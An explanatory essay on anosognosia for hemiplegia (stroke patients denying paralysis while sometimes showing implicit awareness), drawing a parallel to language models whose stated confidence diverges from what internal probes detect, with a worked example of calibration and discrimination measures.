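# Implicit knowledge of deficits despite explicit denial, in stroke patients and in language models

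## Background: denial of paralysis, implicit awareness and a model's reports about itself

Anosognosia is unawareness or denial of one's own deficit after brain damage. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word in 1914 to describe two patients who did not know, or seemed not to know, that right-hemisphere strokes had paralysed the left side of their bodies. This form is called anosognosia for hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body). Patients can be similarly unaware of blindness, memory loss or other deficits.

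*The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2019), a bedside study of 29 people with recent right-hemisphere strokes, describes a man who was asked to grab the examiner's hand with his left hand. His arm did not move, but he claimed that it had, and that he had seen and felt the movement.

A somewhat similar case arises in language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model's output may give an answer a 90 percent chance of being right while measurements from inside the model predict that the answer is wrong. Researchers therefore suspect that some patients and some models register a problem that their reports leave out, which raises the question of what evidence would show that they do.

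### Assessing the denial

Most clinicians assess denial of paralysis with a structured interview. The standard scale, which Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986, scores patients from 0 to 3 by how much prompting they need to acknowledge the paralysis (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025, *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*). Patients who mention the paralysis when the examiner asks a general question about their complaints score 0. Those who mention it only when asked about the strength of their limbs score 1. Those who admit it only after the examiner demonstrates it score 2, and those who never admit it score 3. *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* describes a patient with a score of 3 who, when the doctor asked whether he could move his left hand, grabbed it with his right and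 shook it vigorously.

A later interview ends with a direct test in which the examiner says "Please touch my hand with your left hand" and then asks "Have you done it?" (wording from *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*). Some patients deny the paralysis but admit that they did not reach the hand, while others deny both the paralysis and the failure to reach it.

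The second main method compares two people's ratings. In the Visual Analogue Test for Anosognosia for motor impairment (VATA-M), patients look at drawings of everyday actions, eight that need both hands and four that need both legs, and rate how well they could do each one now. A caregiver rates the patient on the same actions, and the difference between the two ratings measures the patient's anosognosia. For the arms, *Temporal judgments of actions following unilateral brain damage* scores each drawing from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe problem). The maximum discrepancy is therefore 24, when the patient rates all eight drawings 0 and the caregiver rates them all 3. A discrepancy above about 16 counts as severe anosognosia.

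The method matters most after damage to the left hemisphere, which often impairs language. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) reviews a study of 42 such patients. Researchers could interview only 20 of them, and found anosognosia in 2. They could use the drawings with 30, and found it in 12. The rate may have risen from 10 to 40 percent partly because more patients were included and partly because the drawings concern everyday tasks rather than the limb itself. Either way, the old belief that anosognosia rarely follows left-hemisphere damage rested partly on which patients doctors could interview.

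### How common it is, and which brain damage goes with it

Published frequencies of denial of paralysis after right-hemisphere damage range from 13 to 58 percent, according to Simioni and colleagues. Much of that range comes from differences in how severe the denial must be to count. Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, tested patients with right-hemisphere strokes and a weak or paralysed left arm. About three days after the stroke, 18 percent of the patients scored 1 on Bisiach's scale, meaning that they admitted the paralysis at the first direct question, 14 percent scored 2 and 18 percent scored 3. Vocat and colleagues count only scores of 2 and 3, which gives 32 percent; including scores of 1 would give 50 percent. The stricter count seems better, since patients who scored 1 are hardly unaware of their paralysis and may simply have had other complaints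 in mind.

The rate depends just as much on when patients are examined. By the strict count, it fell to 18 percent at one week and 5 percent at six months, though the last figure represents one patient of the 19 the team could re-examine. In the 2019 bedside study, 15 of the 22 patients whom doctors re-examined within a week had come to acknowledge the paralysis. Beccherle and colleagues note that denial may also fluctuate, so that a patient answers correctly at one moment and is unaware again a few moments later.

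No single brain region accounts for the condition. In the first days, Vocat and colleagues linked more severe anosognosia to damage in the insula, a region of cortex folded deep within the side of the brain, and in nearby tissue below the cortex. Denial that persisted at one week was also linked to damage in other areas, including the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, the hippocampus and the amygdala. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, compared the scans of 95 patients with anosognosia and 79 who were paralysed but aware of it. The groups differed in damage to three networks: one for planning and monitoring movement, one for emotion and memory, and one that directs attention to important events. Damage to the networks' tissue and connecting fibres predicted anosognosia best when the analysis combined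 all three networks, and no single network was enough. All 174 patients had right-hemisphere strokes, so the comparison cannot show whether the left hemisphere matters too.

### Explicit, implicit and emergent awareness

Both the interview and the ratings measure explicit awareness, which is what a patient says about the deficit when asked. A patient with a paralyzed left arm who answers "yes" to "Can you move your left arm?" lacks explicit awareness.

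A patient has implicit awareness when their actions, reaction times or bodily responses indicate that they have registered the deficit, even though they don't report it. A standard example is a patient who insists they can walk but refuses to leave their wheelchair. Use of the term varies, and Simioni and colleagues count patients' ratings of two-handed tasks as one way to investigate implicit awareness. But patients state these ratings, so the ratings fit better under explicit awareness.

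Patients with emergent awareness admit their deficit aloud, but only when they are about to attempt an action, while attempting it or just after failing. *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness in patients* (Moro, Pernigo and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of someone who claims to be able to drive a car but takes it back when the time comes to drive. Of the study's 12 patients with anosognosia, three showed emergent awareness and five showed implicit awareness, which the researchers judged from where the good hand gripped a large object.

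Emergent awareness overlaps with a score of 2 on Bisiach's scale, where the patient acknowledges the paralysis after a demonstration. The scale treats this as a milder form of the denial scored as 3. Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, suggest that the two may have different causes. On their account, patients who acknowledge the paralysis after a demonstration had been relying on general knowledge that arms move and on memories from before the stroke, and a failed attempt to move corrects their belief. Patients who still claim to have moved may have lost the ability to compare the movement they intended with the one that took place.

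The wheelchair patient shows a dissociation, in which one ability or measure is impaired while another is spared. On its own, such a case could have a simple explanation. Perhaps awareness is a single capacity that the stroke has weakened, and avoiding a fall requires less of it than answering a doctor's question. Speech would then fail before behaviour, with no separate knowledge behind the behaviour.

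The opposite pattern also occurs, although that explanation predicts it should not. Vocat and colleagues cite reports of patients who admit the paralysis in words and then act as if it did not exist. Together, the two patterns in different people form a double dissociation, which a single scale from more to less awareness cannot easily produce. Bottini and colleagues use the same reasoning for spatial neglect, the failure to attend to one side of space. Some patients have neglect without anosognosia and others have anosognosia without neglect, so the denial cannot just be the result of never attending to the left arm. A double dissociation shows that either measure can be impaired while the other is spared, but it does not establish whether the spared one reflects knowledge of the paralysis.

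### What a language model puts out, and what researchers measure inside it

A language model is a very large mathematical function that developers have fitted to text. It takes the text so far, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

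Researchers obtain a model's stated confidence by asking for it in the prompt, either as a number from 0 to 100 or as a phrase such as "fairly sure". The model generates its reply token by token, like any other text. This procedure does not guarantee that the stated confidence is linked to whatever in the computation made the answer right or wrong. Training may create such a link, or it may teach the model to imitate how confident people write.

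A language model processes its input through many layers of computation to produce its output. At each layer, it has a list of numbers, often thousands of entries long, for each token. These lists are the model's internal activity, or activations. Anyone who can run the model on their own machines can record them, so researchers can get a far more complete record of a model's activity than any scanner gives of a patient's brain.

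A list of several thousand numbers means nothing to the eye, so researchers train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that estimates some property from internal activity. Suppose the property is whether the model's answer will be right. The researchers put a few thousand questions with known answers to the model, and for each one they save the activity h at a chosen layer, say at the last token of the question. They then mark each of the model's answers right or wrong. Next they fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

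p = σ(w·h + b)

comes out high for the right answers and low for the wrong ones. Here w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Finally they test the probe on questions that played no part in the fitting. If it does better than chance, as many such probes do, then h contains information about the coming error in a form that a simple formula can extract. But the researchers supplied the answer key, and it does not follow that any later step of the model's own computation makes use of that information.

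Steering tests whether a model uses a particular direction in its internal activity when it states its confidence. While the model processes a text, researchers add a direction v to its internal activity h, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. One way to find v is to average the activity over cases of high stated confidence and subtract the average over cases of low stated confidence. Researchers can also remove a direction by replacing h with h − (h·v)v, where v has length 1. If either change shifts the stated confidence and little else in the output, the direction has some causal influence on the report.

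### Scoring confidence: calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of being right, so about 80 percent of the answers with a score of 80 percent should be correct. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Each of the ten invented answers below has both a stated confidence and a probe's score.

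| Answer | Result | Stated confidence | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | right | 90% | 70% |
| 3 | right | 90% | 30% |
| 4 | right | 80% | 70% |
| 5 | right | 80% | 70% |
| 6 | wrong | 90% | 70% |
| 7 | wrong | 90% | 30% |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 30% |
| 9 | wrong | 80% | 30% |
| 10 | wrong | 80% | 30% |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Of the five answers with a stated confidence of 90 percent, three are right, a gap of 30 points. Of the five at 80 percent, two are right, a gap of 40 points. The ECE is therefore 35 points. For the probe, four of the five answers at 70 percent are right, as is one of the five at 30 percent, so both gaps and the ECE are 10 points.

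The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, which is 0.5 at chance and 1 when the ranking is perfect. It is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counted as half. There are 25 such pairs here. The right answer has the higher stated confidence in 9 pairs, the same in 12 and a lower one in 4, so the AUROC of stated confidence is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60. For the probe's scores, the corresponding counts are 16, 8 and 1, which give an AUROC of (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80.

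Calibration and discrimination can vary independently. A stated confidence of 50 percent on all ten answers would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC of 0.5 means it would not help find the errors. Halving all the probe's scores would raise its ECE to 25 points and leave its AUROC at 0.80. Discrimination is therefore the better measure of hidden information about errors, because simple rescaling can correct poor calibration but cannot add information about which answers are wrong.

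Answer 7 is the closest case in the table to the patient in the wheelchair, because the report is confident, the answer is wrong, and a measurement that doesn't depend on the report points to the error. But the patient may be staying put because a nurse told them to, and the probe's low score may reflect only that the question belongs to a hard category, which an outsider could have guessed from its wording. An observer can predict the failure in both cases, but that alone doesn't show that the patient or the model has registered it.

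## What patients say and do at the bedside

The idea of implicit awareness grew out of doctors' remarks that some patients' behaviour did not fit their denials. In 1991 Edoardo Bisiach and Giuliano Geminiani wrote that patients who deny their paralysis usually do not object to staying in bed (quoted by Bottini and colleagues). Someone who believed that both legs worked would presumably want to know why they had to stay there.

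But that remark is a clinical impression, and it can be explained without hidden knowledge. Many patients with right-hemisphere strokes seem unconcerned about bad news in general. *The Brain That Misplaced Its Body* (Shreeve, 1995), a magazine report on anosognosia research, describes patients who shrug off news of a malignant tumour or a relative's serious accident, including some who do not deny any paralysis. A patient that indifferent might not object to staying in bed, whatever they believed about their legs. Also, not every patient quietly accepts the limits. After a stroke in 1974 paralysed the US Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas on his left side, he called the paralysis a myth and was still inviting reporters on hiking expeditions weeks later.

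Some of the evidence comes from patients' odd remarks. Mrs. R., a patient of the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran, repeatedly failed to tie a shoelace and later told a student that she had done it "with both hands". Ramachandran commented that people with two working hands feel no need to mention it. Another of his patients said that his paralysed arm was stronger than his good one. Ramachandran took both remarks as examples of what Freud called reaction formation, in which someone gives away an unwelcome thought by insisting too strongly on its opposite. Porcher (2015), in *Can Anosognosia Vindicate Traditionalism about Self-Deception?*, replies that the patients may have been confabulating, or producing false statements without intending to deceive. Even more simply, Mrs. R. may just have been describing the task she was given, which needed both hands.

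Confusion or inattention could also make a patient's words and behaviour disagree. House and Hodges (1988), in *Persistent denial of handicap after infarction of the right basal ganglia*, described a patient who kept denying the handicap but showed no dementia and no visual or sensory neglect, so neither explanation works. The stroke had damaged only structures below the cortex. The case leaves open whether the patient had registered the paralysis implicitly.

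### Answers that change with the question

House and Hodges also noticed that the wording of a question could affect the answer. Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, examined this in 64 stroke patients with one-sided paralysis. They asked patients to rate, from 0 to 10, how well they could in their present state do two-handed tasks such as tying a knot, and then how well the examiner could do them if he were in the patient's state. Some patients gave themselves high ratings but did not overrate the examiner.

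Marcel and colleagues concluded that awareness of the same thing can be split. A patient who gives the examiner a lower rating seems to have some information about the stroke's effects, but it may have come from other people. Staff and relatives have usually told the patient about the paralysis many times, and asking about a healthy doctor who is suddenly "in your state" implies that the state is bad. The patient could answer correctly by repeating what everyone says. It would still be strange that the patient didn't apply this to their own case, but the patient would then be rejecting testimony rather than hiding a perception.

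The answers also varied with the task. Patients were wrong more often, and for longer, about what they could do than about the paralysis itself. Men overestimated their ability to drive more often than women did, perhaps partly out of pride. The study did not report this difference separately for patients with anosognosia, so it may have little to do with the condition.

Marcel and colleagues also asked patients how they would manage the tasks on which they had overrated their ability. Some gave answers that would make sense for a person with two good arms. Others gave bizarre answers, such as "I should use a robot" or a claim that the arm had a cold. The bizarre answers suggest more strongly than Mrs. R.'s remark that the patient had registered some obstacle, because a person with two good arms would not need a robot to tie a knot. The patient may not have registered that the obstacle was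 paralysis.

The study also found that patients differed in how they responded to a failed movement. Some did not notice the failure. Others were explicitly aware of it for a moment, but they seemed to forget it quickly and went back to claiming that they could move.

### The cold-water case

The main question raised by the best-known case in this literature is whether such a record exists. Ramachandran calls the patient BM in *Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome* (1995), and Shreeve, who gives a fuller account, calls her Mrs. M. She was 76 and had suffered a right-hemisphere stroke several days earlier. She knew that she was in hospital, that her daughter had brought her there and that it was Tuesday, but she said she could use both hands. When Ramachandran asked her to point at a student with her left hand, she did not move, and she explained that she hadn't wanted to. A few minutes later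 she told him that the hand in her lap was her son's.

Ramachandran then tried caloric vestibular stimulation, which Bisiach's group had used before him. The examiner pours cold water into one ear, which disturbs the organ of balance. The brain then receives signals as if the head were turning, and the eyes begin to flick from side to side. The signals also reach areas that track the body's position, and water in the left ear acts mainly on the right hemisphere. Bisiach's patient, a woman in her eighties, had insisted that her arm belonged to her mother. After the water, she said it was her own. The effect lasted from 15 seconds to two hours, and each time she then went back to her earlier claim.

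With Mrs. M., Ramachandran waited for the eye movements and then asked whose arm was lying in her lap. She said it was hers, of course, and that it was paralysed. When he asked how long it had been paralysed, she said continuously, for several days. Several hours later she was denying the paralysis again and did not remember admitting it. According to *Phantom worlds of the mind*, a Times Higher Education book review that retells the case, she also denied having admitted it.

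Ramachandran inferred that her brain had been recording the paralysis throughout, because she correctly said how long it had lasted and the stimulation could not have given her that information. He thought the stimulation let her access what she already knew, and described this as a "repressed" memory coming to the surface. This is hard to reconcile with another conclusion in the same paper, where he argued from patients' choices between one-handed and two-handed tasks that they had no tacit knowledge of the paralysis. Both conclusions can be true only if the record existed but could not influence those choices.

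Alternatively, Mrs. M. may have worked out the answer on the spot. Once the water had enabled her to recognise that her arm was paralysed, she needed only to remember that she had come into hospital several days before. People had also been telling her for days that her left side was paralysed, and she could have inferred from being asked how long it had lasted that it was not new. Porcher raises a related worry that patients who say after stimulation that they had been aware all along may be showing hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning something, that one knew it before. Mrs. M. said only how long her arm had been paralysed, not that she had known about it.

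A better test would have been to ask her about particular failures, such as being unable to point at the student with her left hand, which she could not have inferred from the date of her stroke. Shreeve does not report that anyone asked her this. He does write that, while the water was having its effect, she showed no knowledge of ever having denied the paralysis. This counts somewhat against the idea that she had regained a full memory of those days, because the failures and the denials had happened together.

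Evidence from temporary paralysis also makes it less obvious that patients store a memory of their weakness that they cannot reach. Before some epilepsy operations, doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere at a time, which briefly weakens the opposite side of the body. Bayne's *Anosognosia, Schizophrenia, and Multiplicity* cites a study in which 27 of 31 patients could not recall the weakness in their left arm about fifteen minutes after an injection on the right side, when the drug had worn off. If the brain kept a record of the weakness that only a working right hemisphere could reach, most of these patients should have been able to report it. The comparison with stroke patients is loose, though, because these patients had not had strokes and the drug may have disturbed memory in its own way.

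On balance, the case shows that Mrs. M. could recognise her paralysis under stimulation, so the stroke had not permanently removed this ability. Her answer about the preceding days does not settle whether she had registered the failures as they happened.

### Later stimulation cases

Other patients have since shown temporary remission. *Remission of anosognosia for right hemiplegia and neglect after caloric vestibular stimulation*, by Ronchi and colleagues, describes treating an ambidextrous patient who denied being paralysed on the right side after a left-hemisphere stroke. Simioni and colleagues report that the patient's score on Bisiach's scale fell from 3, the most severe, to 0, and that the improvement lasted two days. The patient had many chances to notice new failures in that time, so the remission cannot show that the awareness came from old ones.

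Gandola, Sedda and colleagues (2014), in *Selective improvement of anosognosia for hemiplegia during transcranial direct current stimulation*, applied a weak electric current through the scalp over a patient's right premotor cortex and compared it with a sham session. The patient judged his ability to make simple movements under three conditions: without trying to move, after trying with his eyes closed, and after trying with his eyes open. The current reduced his false experience of having moved, but only after he had tried with his eyes open.

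This result bears on the dispute about Mrs. M. If the current had given the patient access to memories of earlier failures, his judgement should also have improved when he made no attempt to move. It improved only when he tried to move and saw that his arm stayed still. Gandola and colleagues conclude that the stimulation restored his ability to compare expected and actual movements. This is awareness of a new failure, much like emergent awareness. The case shows that stimulation can produce an admission without uncovering an old memory, but one patient with damage on both sides of the brain cannot show that cold water works in the same way.

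Cold water may also change what patients feel. Bottini and colleagues describe a patient who had disowned a limb and accepted it again after the stimulation. The patient's body temperature rose as the sense of ownership returned. The researchers offer two possible explanations. The water may alter signals from inside the body, which would give the patient fresh information about the limb, or the stimulation may reach neighbouring brain areas that control temperature and the sense of ownership.

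### Admitting the paralysis but acting as if able

The opposite mismatch takes several forms. Bayne mentions patients who acknowledge their paralysis when asked directly, but then try to get out of bed or take up their knitting. Others admit the paralysis but deny its consequences. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) mentions one patient who eventually admitted the paralysis when confronted, but did not appear to believe it. In the 2019 bedside study, several patients who had begun to acknowledge that their arm was paralysed still claimed to have moved it.

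An admission can therefore be as unreliable as a denial as evidence of what a patient knows. Beccherle and colleagues warn that patients who repeat the same interview may learn which replies the examiner expects. A patient might say "my arm is paralysed" for that reason and still plan activities that need two working arms. Porcher makes a similar point about patients who admit, after gentle prodding, that the arm does not work. They may have known it before, or they may have just learned it from the conversation. Ramachandran noted that such patients seem untroubled by the admission, which would be surprising if they had finally faced a painful truth.

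These cases also weaken any general rule that behaviour reveals what a patient really knows. A patient who admits the paralysis and fully understands that they cannot walk may still start to get up out of habit, as people reach for a light switch during a power cut. Under such a rule, this attempt would show a hidden belief that they are healthy, just as staying in bed would show hidden knowledge of the paralysis in a patient who denies it.

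### What a case report can establish

Mrs. M.'s case shows that a patient who firmly denies paralysis can sometimes recognise it. Case reports cannot show how common this is, because doctors tend to write up the patients who surprise them. Estimating that requires examining a whole series of patients in the same way. The 2019 study found signs of implicit knowledge of weakness in 24 percent of its patients as they attempted movements, which suggests that cases like hers are a minority.

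Case reports rarely rule out ordinary reasons for what a patient does. Someone who has spent a week in bed may stay there out of habit, because they are exhausted, or because a nurse told them to. To tell these reasons apart from implicit awareness, researchers need to offer patients a choice between equally tiring options that staff have given no instructions about, and compare their choices with those of equally paralysed patients who know they are paralysed.

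## Experiments on which actions patients choose

If patients who deny a paralysis have still registered it, they might avoid tasks that need two hands, or place the good hand where it can do the task alone. Researchers have tested both possibilities and checked whether patients change their minds when they try to move.

### Choosing between one-handed and two-handed tasks

Ramachandran reported the first test of this kind in the 1995 paper that also describes Mrs. M. He let patients choose between a two-handed task, such as tying a shoelace, and a one-handed task, such as stacking blocks. The two-handed task offered a larger prize, for example $5 instead of $2. Patients who know about their paralysis should choose the one-handed task, because it is the only one they can complete. Paralysed patients without anosognosia did this. Patients with anosognosia kept choosing the two-handed task,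 and Ramachandran concluded that they had no tacit knowledge of the paralysis.

The prizes make that conclusion a little too strong. Suppose a patient is certain to manage the blocks and privately estimates a probability p of tying the shoelace. The expected prize is $2 for the blocks and 5p dollars for the shoelace, so the shoelace is the better bet whenever p is above 0.4. A patient who expected to fail half the time would still choose it, provided there was no penalty for failing. The experiment therefore rules out firm knowledge of the deficit, but patients could still have seriously doubted their ability. The choice is also deliberate, and patients may make it by consulting the same belief that they express in an interview. The results do suggest that the denials were sincere, since patients acted on them and gave up a prize they could easily have won.

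Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala turned the idea into a standard test without prizes, the Errand Choice Test, in *Unawareness for motor impairment and distorted perception of task difficulty* (2018). Patients look at drawings of 16 pairs of everyday tasks, such as combing hair (one hand) and folding a sheet (two hands), and indicate which task in each pair would be easier for them in their current situation. The questions never mention paralysis.

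Some one-handed tasks are easier than the two-handed alternative for anybody, so the researchers weighted the pairs. They asked 64 healthy volunteers to choose twice, once as they were and once imagining that they could not move one arm. When the choice was between rubbing their nose and clapping, 53 percent chose rubbing their nose as they were, and 98 percent chose it when imagining the paralysis. That choice is therefore worth the difference, 45 points. The maximum score over all the pairs is 405, and volunteers imagining a paralysed arm averaged 389. The researchers counted patients who scored below 318 as unaware.

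The patients also completed the VATA-M questionnaire. Of 71 patients with damage to either hemisphere, 25 percent were unaware of their deficits on both tests, 21 percent only on the questionnaire and 6 percent only on the Errand Choice Test. The 21 percent look like good candidates for implicit awareness, since they overrated their ability to do two-handed tasks but judged one-handed tasks easier.

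Part of that figure may come from where the researchers set the cut-offs. The questionnaire's cut-off includes mild cases, which made up 8 of the 35 patients it identified as unaware, whereas Cocchini and colleagues deliberately set a strict cut-off for the choice test. A slightly unaware patient could therefore be classed as unaware by the questionnaire but not by the choice test, even if the two kinds of awareness were equally impaired. The cut-offs can't explain the 6 percent (four patients) who were classed as unaware only by the stricter choice test. These patients admitted their difficulties on the questionnaire but misjudged which tasks would be hard.

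Patients below the cut-off averaged 235.8, very close to the 241.0 of healthy volunteers choosing as themselves, while patients above it averaged 387.1. The gap between the two groups of patients is expected, because the researchers formed the groups by this same score. The match with the healthy volunteers is more interesting, although choosing at random would give a fairly similar average of about 203. But random choice is unlikely, because the patients had also passed two check questions with obvious answers, and the 28 who repeated the test a few days later scored much as they had before (a correlation of 0.91). The patients below the cut-off seem to have chosen as people with two working hands would, which agrees with what Ramachandran saw.

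### Attempting two-handed tasks

Patients who choose a two-handed task might still approach it sensibly with one hand. Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, tested this in 30 patients with right-hemisphere damage. They gave the patients the VATA-M and a series of tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one, and scored how each patient approached the tasks.

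Patients with anosognosia tended to act as if they could use both hands, but some patients who denied the paralysis took a one-handed approach. The questionnaire and the action test could give conflicting results in individual patients, and feedback seemed to affect the two measures differently. Cocchini and colleagues took this as a sign that anosognosia has more than one mechanism.

A smaller 2013 study by Garbarini, Piedimonte and colleagues, *Dissociations and similarities in motor intention and motor awareness*, compared two paralysed patients who had anosognosia with two who were aware of their paralysis. To lift a tray with two handles, the aware patients put the good hand underneath, in the middle. The patients with anosognosia took hold of one handle, as if the paralysed hand would take the other. To open a bottle, the aware patients gripped it between their legs, while the others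 turned the top as if the paralysed hand were holding the bottle. The same difference appeared in all six tasks that allowed a one-handed solution. The Errand Choice Test paper later cited this study as evidence that patients adopt one-handed strategies, but only the aware patients in it did so.

Holding one handle may not establish that a patient planned to lift with both hands. The same study included two patients with motor neglect, who are not paralysed but hardly use the left arm unless someone urges them to. Both also took one handle and left the other alone. Researchers often explain motor neglect as a failure to form the intention to move. If that is right, someone can take one handle without planning to use the other hand.

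### Where patients grip a large object

Moro and colleagues saw a weakness in comparing a questionnaire with a separate action test. If one is harder, patients will fail it more often whatever they know. Their 2011 study therefore took a statement and an action from the same task.

The participants were 12 patients with a completely paralysed arm and anosognosia, tested an average of 75 days after their strokes. The examiner showed each patient an object and asked how many hands they would use to lift it and hold it level. If the patient said two, the examiner demonstrated the lift with both hands. Then the patient picked up the object. The examiner presented each of the five objects four times.

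The researchers measured how far the thumb was from the object's right end, as a percentage of the object's length. A score of 0 means the extreme right, where the right hand would go if the left hand were taking the other end. A score of 50 means the middle, where one hand can balance the object. The researchers counted patients who averaged above 25 as implicitly aware. The last column of the table comes from a second task, on emergent awareness.

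| Patient | Rod (130 cm) | Umbrella (96 cm) | Tray (46 cm) | Basin (31 cm) | Saucepan (24 cm) | Average | Emergent awareness (0–15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 50 | 40.0 | 4 |
| TD | 36 | 21 | 28 | 30 | 30 | 28.7 | 3 |
| DG | 44 | 36 | 8 | 26 | 27 | 28.1 | 3 |
| CF | 37 | 43 | 26 | 19 | 10 | 27.0 | 4 |
| CB | 35 | 16 | 34 | 17 | 24 | 25.2 | 4 |
| GH | 48 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19.5 | 4 |
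| MD | 38 | 39 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 17.6 | 7 |
| SA | 31 | 37 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 16.0 | 1 |
| SG | 31 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 2 | 10.2 | 8 |
| PS | 15 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 | 6 |
| NC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 9 |
| AG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 14 |

All 12 said they would use both hands, but five of them (FG, TD, DG, CF and CB) gripped the objects far enough in to pass the cut-off. NC and AG took every object by its right end. The other five moved their grip inwards mainly on the rod or the umbrella, the two longest objects.

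The number of patients who pass depends heavily on the object. Nine of the 12 would have been above 25 percent on the rod alone, but only three on the saucepan alone. Moro and colleagues suggest that a long object may draw a patient's attention, and therefore the hand, towards the left. The grip would then reflect better awareness of space rather than awareness of the paralysis.

The inward grip on the rod may have an even simpler explanation, because people who lift a long rod with both hands don't usually hold it by the tips. If they keep their hands 45 cm apart, the right hand is about a third of the way along a 130 cm rod, which is roughly where most of these patients put it. So we would expect the same grip from someone who believes they have two working hands. Nobody in the study lifted the objects with two working hands, so there is no baseline to compare the patients with.

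The shorter objects make a better test, because a two-handed grip on a tray, a basin or a saucepan has to be at the edges. On these three objects, the five patients who passed the cut-off averaged between 18 and 42 percent, and the other seven between 0 and 6. This clear gap suggests that the five really were doing something different, even though the 25 percent cut-off is arbitrary and CB passed it by only 0.2 points.

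Still, these five are a mixed group. In a longer interview, TD acknowledged the paralysis of both arm and leg and denied only its effects on everyday life, so TD's grip is little evidence of implicit knowledge. FG, the clearest case, was the only patient with left-hemisphere damage. Most of the five also gripped the objects well short of the middle, where the aware patients held them.

Neglect could have distorted the results in the other direction, by keeping patients' hands at the right end. To check this, the researchers gave the task to five patients who had neglect but knew they were paralysed. All five said they would use only the right hand, and their average grips were between 43 and 50 percent. Neglect alone therefore does not force the hand to the right end, so it is unlikely to explain what NC and AG did.

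PS showed the reverse pattern. He had met the criterion for anosognosia on the initial bedside test, but in the longer interview he seemed well aware of his paralysis, scoring 1 on a scale where 23 is the most severe unawareness. Faced with the objects, he said every time that he would use both hands, and he took the tray, the basin and the saucepan by their right ends. Moro and colleagues describe this as preserved verbal awareness without implicit awareness, but what PS said was also wrong once an object was in front of him. Like the patients who admit that they are paralysed and then reach for their knitting, he acknowledged his paralysis in general but did not take it into account in what he said or did about a particular lift.

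### Admitting the paralysis during the attempt

The second task in the 2011 study measured emergent awareness, one level in an older three-level model of awareness after head injury. Patients attempted five two-handed actions: tying a knot, closing a coffee pot, clapping, dealing cards and cutting paper. The examiner asked how well they could do each action before, during and after the attempt. Patients scored 3 if they admitted the problem on hearing the instruction, 2 if they admitted it while trying, 1 if only after failing, and 0 if they never did.

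NC, SG and AG scored high enough to count as having emergent awareness. AG and NC, the two patients who had taken every object by its right end, scored 14 and 9 out of 15. None of the five patients who had passed the cut-off for grip scored above 4. Across all 12 patients, the correlation between the two tasks was −0.68, so patients who adapted their grip more tended to admit less about their deficits.

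If awareness were a single capacity, the correlation should have been positive. It may have been negative because a patient who fully plans a two-handed action fails conspicuously and so notices the failure, while a patient whose good hand has already adapted may have less to notice. This is a guess, since the two tasks used different actions.

With only 12 patients, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.9 to −0.2, rather than the observed −0.68. Moro and colleagues also found that a lack of implicit awareness was associated with damage to different brain areas than a lack of emergent awareness. They warn that such contrasts rest on very few patients and need confirmation.

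*Modulating anosognosia for hemiplegia* (D'Imperio, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2017) followed this up with eight patients who had anosognosia and eight who were aware of their paralysis. The patients rated their ability to do 20 actions that were impossible for them. They gave these ratings in an interview, just before trying each action, while trying it and after failing. Half of the actions were dangerous, such as going down stairs or cutting one's nails with scissors, and half were safer, such as turning over in bed or drawing a line with a ruler. Staff stopped each attempt before anyone could get hurt.

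Patients with anosognosia rated themselves lower during and after the attempts than they had beforehand, which supports the idea of emergent awareness. Their answers about actions they had not attempted improved slightly, but the improvement was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Danger also lowered the ratings, even before patients tried to move. Aware patients gave dangerous actions lower ratings too. The unaware patients' lower ratings could mean that they had some inkling of the paralysis and that it influenced them when an action was dangerous. But D'Imperio and colleagues acknowledge that everyone avoids danger where possible, so a patient may say "I can't" simply to avoid doing something frightening, and the answer would then be correct by coincidence.

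D'Imperio and colleagues see a better hint of implicit awareness in another result. Patients with anosognosia gave more realistic ratings for whole-body actions, such as standing up, than for actions with the hands. Unlike using scissors, which can hurt anyone, standing up is dangerous only for someone who is paralysed. But the patients were all in wheelchairs and practised whole-body movements every day in rehabilitation, while they rarely tried the two-handed tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the patients may have learned from this practice.

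### When the good hand moves as if both were moving

Another group of experiments looked for the effects of a plan to move the paralysed hand. They used the fact that healthy people find it hard to do different things with their two hands at once. Someone who draws lines with the right hand and circles with the left usually draws lines that bulge into ovals, because the plan for one hand interferes with the other. Researchers call this interference bimanual coupling.

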